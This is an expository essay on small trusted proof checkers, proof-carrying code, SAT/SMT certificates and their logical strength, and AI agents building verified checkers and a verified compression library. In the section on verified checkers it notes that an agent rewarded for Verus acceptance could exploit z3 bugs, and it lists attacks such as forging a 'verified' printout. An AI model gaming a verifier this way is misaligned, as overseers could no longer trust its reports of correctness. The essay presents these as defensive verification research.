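They can fit together by design, as they did in the false Collatz disproof. But an attacker who submits a certificate doesn't also write the checker's correctness proof. People wrote Milawa's correctness proof years before today's AI provers existed, and anyone can rerun it after HOL4's developers fix a bug. This defence would be weaker if the same AI system produced both the correctness proof and the certificates, and several systems should then check the correctness proof before anyone relies on it.

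If each of five systems had to verify all five, including itself, that would take 25 large proofs. Carneiro suggests writing one correctness proof for each system and using programs to translate these proofs between systems. Translations can be chained, so five proofs and a handful of translators would be enough.

Translation does not protect against errors in the definitions. If the description of the processor is wrong, every translated proof will be about the same wrong processor. Carneiro's x86 model, for instance, is based on an existing one in the Sail language, so the two could share a mistake. Catching it would take an independently written description or tests against a real chip.

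Verifying a very small checker may not reduce the amount that people have to read. A specification that describes both the x86 processor and the proof system may well be longer than Carneiro's 730-line verifier. But verification covers errors that nobody would find by reading the C code, such as a fault that the compiler introduces, and people can reuse the description of the processor to verify any other program.

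## Checking proofs about programs

A proof that a checker is correct is a proof about a program. Engineers also want proofs about compilers, cryptographic code and the large amounts of code that AI agents now write. The mathematics in these proofs is often simple, but every theorem depends on a description of the programming language or processor, and that description can be long.

### Safety and termination

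A *safety* property says that something bad never happens, for example that a program never reads outside its memory. This is a Π1 sentence, because for any input and any number of steps, a computer can run the program that far and look. *Termination* means that the program halts on every input, which is a Π2 sentence. The following loop adds up the n entries of an array a, numbered from 0:

```
i := 0
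s := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

To prove that the loop never reads outside the array, we show by induction that i is at most n whenever the program reaches the test. At first i is 0. The program enters the loop only if i < n, and then adds 1, so i is still at most n at the next test. Each read comes right after a successful test, when i is between 0 and n − 1. If the programmer had written i ≤ n, the last pass would read a[n], which does not exist, and a single run would reveal the error.

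The program terminates because n − i starts at n and falls by 1 on each pass, and the loop stops when it reaches 0. If each line counts as one step, the program halts after exactly 3n + 3 steps. This sharper claim is Π1, since for any given n a computer can check it by running the program for 3n + 3 steps. As with other Π1 theorems, the user only has to trust that the base theory is consistent, while a proof of halting with no time limit requires more trust.

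A theory can prove that a program always halts only if the program computes one of the theory's provably total functions. S^1_2 can prove that the loop above halts if the array is part of the input, because the number of steps is then proportional to the length of the input. But if the input is only a number n, written in binary, and the program counts up to n, a record of the run would have more than n digits. S^1_2 cannot prove that numbers of that size always exist, but EFA can.

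PA has a limit too, as Goodstein's theorem shows. This program computes a Goodstein sequence from any starting value of x:

```
b := 2
while x > 0:
    write x in base b, exponents included
    replace every b by b + 1, and subtract 1
    b := b + 1
```

The program always halts, but PA cannot prove it. PA can easily prove that b never falls below 2, which is a safety property of the same program. It can also prove statements of the form "if the program halts, its output is correct", which are Π1 as long as a computer can check the output. A user who needs guaranteed halting can often get it by making the program stop after a fixed number of steps.

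If PA is consistent, there are safe programs that it cannot prove safe. One example is a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and reads a forbidden address if it finds one. Programs that people want to verify rarely behave like this.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula introduced *proof-carrying code*. Someone who sends a program to run on another person's computer includes a proof that the program obeys that computer's safety policy. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so its owner doesn't have to trust the sender or the compiler.

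Necula's system had a fairly large trusted base. A 23,000-line program read the machine code and generated a formula that should be true only if the code was safe. The sender proved that formula, using rules about data types that the host accepted as axioms. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) proposed starting instead from the "smallest possible set of axioms". The sender would have to prove everything else, including the rules about types, from higher-order logic and a few axioms of arithmetic.

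This requires stating safety in logic. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, did so for the Sparc processor, in these stages:

1. **Machine state.** A state is a pair (r, m). The function r gives the contents of each register, and m gives the contents of each memory address. One register, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction.
2. **Step relation.** This relates each state (r, m) to the state (r′, m′) after one instruction. For an instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the result in register 1, r′(1) = r(2) + r(3), while the other general registers and the memory stay the same. The relation also has to decode instructions, which are stored as numbers. In a simplified encoding that Appel and colleagues use as an example, this addition is 3 · 2²⁶ + 1 · 2²¹ + 2 · 2¹⁶ + 3 = 203,554,819.
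3. **Safety policy.** Suppose programs may read only addresses 0 to 999. The definition of a "load" instruction then includes the condition that its address is in this range. If the address is 1,000, the step relation gives no next state, even though the real processor would carry on.
4. **Safe state.** A state is safe if every state that the machine can reach from it has a next state. The machine therefore never gets stuck at a forbidden or illegal instruction.
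5. **Safe program.** A program is safe if, wherever we load it in memory and whatever the other registers and addresses contain, starting it gives a safe state.

A program that loops forever is safe by this definition, since it always has a next state. The definition refers to all functions r and m, but a finite run uses only finitely many of their values. The safety theorem is therefore equivalent to a Π1 sentence about finite tables.

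The foundational system had a trusted base of 2,668 lines, about a tenth of the roughly 26,000 in Necula's:

| Trusted part | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, in C | 803 | 30% |
| Logic | 135 | 5% |
| Arithmetic | 160 | 6% |
| How the processor encodes instructions | 460 | 17% |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 | 38% |
| Definition of safety | 105 | 4% |

Apart from the checker, the trusted base consists of 1,865 lines of specification. Of these, 295 cover logic and arithmetic, and 1,465 describe the processor. Even removing the axioms altogether would shrink the trusted base by only 11%, so choosing a weaker theory would have made little difference to how much the user had to trust.

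A weaker logic might have made the trusted base larger. Robert Boyer and Yuan Yu had described part of a Motorola processor in a first-order logic without quantifiers, and their description was more than twice as long as the one Appel and colleagues wrote for the Sparc in higher-order logic. Appel and colleagues concede that the Motorola chip is much more complex, but they suspect that most of the difference comes from higher-order logic, which let them define a pattern shared by many instructions once and reuse it.

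Simplifying the checker can also make the specification longer. Appel and colleagues wrote their proofs in Twelf, which lets users omit details that it can infer. The code that infers them is about 5,000 lines long, so they did not want it in the trusted base. But when Twelf filled in the details automatically, the specification grew from 1,700 lines to 11,000. They instead rewrote the specification by hand with every detail included, which added only 124 lines.

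Most of the reduction from 26,000 lines came from removing the program that produced the safety formula. Replacing the assumed typing rules with proved ones saved fewer lines, but it removed the risk of relying on an unsound rule. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses* (Wu, Appel and Stump, 2003) reports that other researchers had found such a rule in SpecialJ, a proof-carrying system for Java.

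Proofs in the first foundational system could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Necula's later proofs were about an eighth of the program's size, not counting a file of type information. Wu and colleagues combined short proofs with a small trusted base. In their system, the sender first provides typing rules with a proof that each one is sound, and the checker verifies those proofs once. Each program then needs only a short hint about how to apply the rules, which the checker does with an interpreter for simple logic programs. This added 366 lines to the trusted base.

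*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Before an agent can take an action, such as calling a software tool, it must supply a proof that the action preserves a stated constraint. The agent can change its strategy freely because the system checks only the proof for each action.

### What a SAT certificate asserts

Many proofs about programs come from SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of *clauses* about true-or-false variables and looks for values that make every clause true. To verify a circuit, an engineer writes clauses that describe an input on which the circuit goes wrong. If the solver finds suitable values, anyone can check them. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there is no such input, but the user needs a certificate to confirm this. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

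1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps:

5. x (using 1 and 2)
6. the empty clause (using 5, 3 and 4)

To check step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, and clause 2 fails, so x must be true. In step 6, clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails, so the empty clause follows. The empty clause contains nothing that could be true, which means no values satisfy the original four clauses. This method is called *reverse unit propagation*.

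The certificate above is in the style of LRAT, a format that lists, in order, the clauses to use at each step. An older format, DRAT, omits them, so the checker has to search for them. LRAT certificates are longer, but the checker is simpler and faster.

Both formats also allow steps in which the new clause does not follow from the earlier ones. Such a step asserts only that if some values satisfy all the earlier clauses, then some values satisfy those clauses and the new one. This is enough for a proof of unsatisfiability, because no values satisfy the empty clause at the end. Buss and Thapen (2019), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, give the example of introducing a new variable x to mean "p and q", with these clauses:

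- x or not p or not q
- not x or p
- not x or q

The earlier clauses do not imply any of these, since they do not mention x. But adding them is harmless, because we can always give x the value of "p and q".

The checker picks one part of the new clause C, say p. For every earlier clause of the form "not p or D", it confirms by reverse unit propagation that "C or D" follows from the earlier clauses. This is enough because any values that satisfy all the earlier clauses but not C can be changed to satisfy C as well, by making p true. Only a clause of the form "not p or D" could fail after that change. But "C or D" held before the change and C did not, so D held, and it still does.

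The certificates can be very large. Philipp's tests used 206 LRAT certificates that take up 21 gigabytes in total, and the largest is 4.6 gigabytes. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that however we colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in one colour. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Certificates can include steps that delete clauses, so the checker doesn't have to keep every clause in memory.

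SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic and other theories, so their certificates need more kinds of steps. For example, the inequalities x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 contradict each other. A certificate can show this by giving a multiplier for each inequality, in this case 1 for all three. Multiplying and adding gives x + y + 1 + 1 ≥ 3 + x + y, or 2 ≥ 3, which is false.

### How weak the logic of a certificate is

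Checking a SAT certificate takes very little logic, and how little can be measured precisely. A *Frege system* is an ordinary textbook calculus for "and", "or" and "not". An *extended Frege* system also lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula. Krajíček (2019) explains in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that extended Frege is equivalent to extended resolution, a system that works with clauses, meaning that a program can translate proofs between the two in polynomial time. Kołodziejczyk and Thapen (2024) note in *The strength of the dominance rule* that DRAT is equivalent to both.

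Abbreviations can make proofs much shorter. By the pigeonhole principle, n pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n − 1 holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a system of clauses without abbreviations, needs exponentially long proofs of this principle. With abbreviations, there is a proof of polynomial size. We suppose that the n pigeons do each have their own hole, then remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, we move it to the hole that the removed pigeon left empty. We introduce new variables to describe the resulting arrangement of n − 1 pigeons, and repeat the step until two pigeons must share one hole.

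The matching theory of arithmetic is PV, which Cook introduced in 1975 in *Feasibly Constructive Proofs and the Propositional Calculus*. PV is similar to PRA, but it has symbols only for functions computable in polynomial time. Its formulas are equations, and its induction goes through the digits of a number, as S^1_2's does. Cook was concerned that a proof of a statement about every x might give no practical way to verify it for a particular x. If PV proves f(x) = g(x), the proof gives a way to verify the equation for any particular x in a number of steps polynomial in the length of x. *Bounded Arithmetic II* (Buss, 2019) describes this as the philosophy behind the whole field and also applies it to Π2 theorems. On this view, a feasible proof that a function is total should give a feasible way to compute it.

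*The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) states Cook's theorem linking the two systems in two parts:

- PV proves that extended Frege is sound.
- If PV proves a statement for every x, then extended Frege has polynomial-size proofs of a series of propositional formulas that express it.

For the equation x + y = y + x on binary numbers of n digits, the propositional formula has 2n variables, one for each digit of x and y, and expresses that adding x and y in either order gives the same digits. The extended Frege proof uses new variables for the carries. *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) points out that the clauses that introduce a new variable are the same ones that force a gate in a circuit to give the right output. A single short proof in PV therefore corresponds to a separate proof about circuits of each width, such as 8, 32 or 64 bits.

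The first part of the theorem implies that someone who trusts PV, which is weaker than EFA, can trust DRAT's rules. Newer certificates need a slightly stronger theory than PV. Solvers often save time by using symmetry; in the pigeonhole problem, for example, all the holes are interchangeable, so the solver can fix the order in which it considers them. A certificate system connected with the checker VeriPB has a *dominance* rule for this. The rule is sound because if any assignments satisfy the clauses, one of them comes first in dictionary order. PV does not seem able to prove that a first one always exists, but the next theory in the series, T^1_2, can. Kołodziejczyk and Thapen show that the main version of this system corresponds exactly to T^1_2. As of 2024, nobody had proved that the system is stronger than DRAT, though most logicians would expect it to be.

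Some of the certificates may be long because these systems are weak, but a stronger system wouldn't always help. Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that a system with polynomial-size proofs of every propositional truth exists only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### AI agents that build verified checkers

Program verifiers often rely on SMT solvers without checking their results. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates each program and its specification into a series of queries for the solver z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them, Verus accepts the program. An AI agent rewarded whenever Verus accepts its code has an incentive to exploit any bug in z3.

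Philipp's project, published in November 2026, removes z3 from the trusted base. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. For each kind of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL, proved a simple checker correct, and generated a program from it. In most cases, they then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. After reviewers approved a specification, the agents working from it were not allowed to change it.

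Verus relies on z3, so using it to verify the checkers looks circular. To address this, the agents modified z3 to produce certificates, and the new checkers checked every answer z3 gave while Verus was verifying the checkers. Across the checkers and 17 small example programs, z3 answered 3,726 questions, and every answer passed. Checking took about as long as running Verus. The LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single processor core, and about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an earlier verified checker. However, cake_lpr is proved correct down to its machine code, while the new checker relies on the Rust compiler.

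The results do not show how well the method would work on other Rust code, because the author or the agents wrote all the example programs, and the certificate format covers what those programs needed.

The project also found that several existing checkers accept false certificates. For example, lrat-check accepts an empty clause with no justification. Another checker, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8, because a leading zero means base 8 in the programming language C, so it can find a contradiction between two clauses about different variables. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. When a user assumed x = 1, withdrew it and assumed x = 2, Sundance reported a contradiction, and its certificate was a valid proof for the wrong problem.

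The new system had faults too. One part checks the last stage of Verus's translation from programs to questions, and its specification failed four of six reviews. In the fourth, a reviewer found that two parts of the system read a specially written symbol differently, which allowed a false result to pass. The agents' own tests had all passed each time. Attacks on the finished system never got a false certificate past the verified checkers, but they exposed six gaps in the surrounding tools. For example, someone could change the few lines that print the verdict to print "verified" for a certificate the checker had rejected.

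The remaining trusted base includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the first stages of Verus's translation, about 8,500 lines of code for reading files and printing results, and the specifications. The Isabelle specifications have 2,546 lines:

| What the specification covers | Lines |
|---|---|
| SAT certificates | 26 |
| Answer-set programs, a rule language for search problems | 150 |
| SMT questions from Verus | 489 |
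| Computer integers and floating-point numbers | 895 |
| Verus's intermediate language | 986 |

The pattern is the same as in Appel's system. Unsatisfiability takes only 26 lines to specify, while the number formats and languages that real programs use take hundreds. The unverified stages of Verus are also a risk, since Philipp knows of three bugs in them that let false statements through. All the agents used models from one family, so their reviews may have missed the same errors.

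### A verified compression library

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the program would not know the code was verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere.

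One bug was in Lean's runtime, which reserves n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. It computes the sum with 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can trigger this.

The other was in the code that opens ZIP archives. The code used a file's stated size without checking it against the real size, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The proofs did not cover this part of the library.

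A weaker theory than Lean's would not have prevented either fault. The theorem about compression would hold even for two functions that returned their input unchanged, so a useful compression library also needs theorems about the file format and tests of how small the files are.

### Whether a weak theory helps with code

Weak systems work well for the routine parts of a proof about a program. A SAT solver can often settle a question about 64-bit numbers without human help, and a small, fast checker can verify its certificate. These advantages come from restricting the language and the rules, and they would mostly disappear if every certificate could use all of higher-order logic.

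Specifications, however, are easier to read in higher-order logic than in propositional logic. In higher-order logic, we can say in one line that an array is sorted: if i < j, then a(i) ≤ a(j). Saying the same about eight 32-bit numbers in propositional logic takes hundreds of clauses. Even specifications at a somewhat higher level than propositional logic are easy to get wrong. When Philipp's agents deliberately put 18 errors into the program that reads questions about computer arithmetic, their original tests missed 15 of them. One of the missed errors confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The official description of one floating-point conversion, taken literally, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

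These problems come from a language that is hard to read rather than from weak axioms. Carneiro's description of the x86 processor shows that a theory no stronger than PA can describe real hardware if it has enough definitions. Users can therefore keep the axioms weak without writing everything in a bare language.

It also helps to use different systems for the statement and the proof. Philipp's checker for computer arithmetic translates a statement about fixed-size numbers, such as 64-bit ones, into clauses. An Isabelle theorem guarantees that the clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the original statement is. The weak system then checks a SAT certificate showing that the clauses are unsatisfiable, so people read only the original statement. The user has to trust Isabelle's stronger logic for the theorem about the translation, but one proof of that theorem covers every statement the checker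 receives.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) suggests another way to reduce misreadings. For each specification, AI agents also write a simpler version, and Lean checks that the original implies it. The simpler version may leave something out, but it cannot be stronger than what the agents proved. It does not show that the agents specified the right things. For example, a clearer version of lean-zip's compression theorem would still not cover the code that opens archives.
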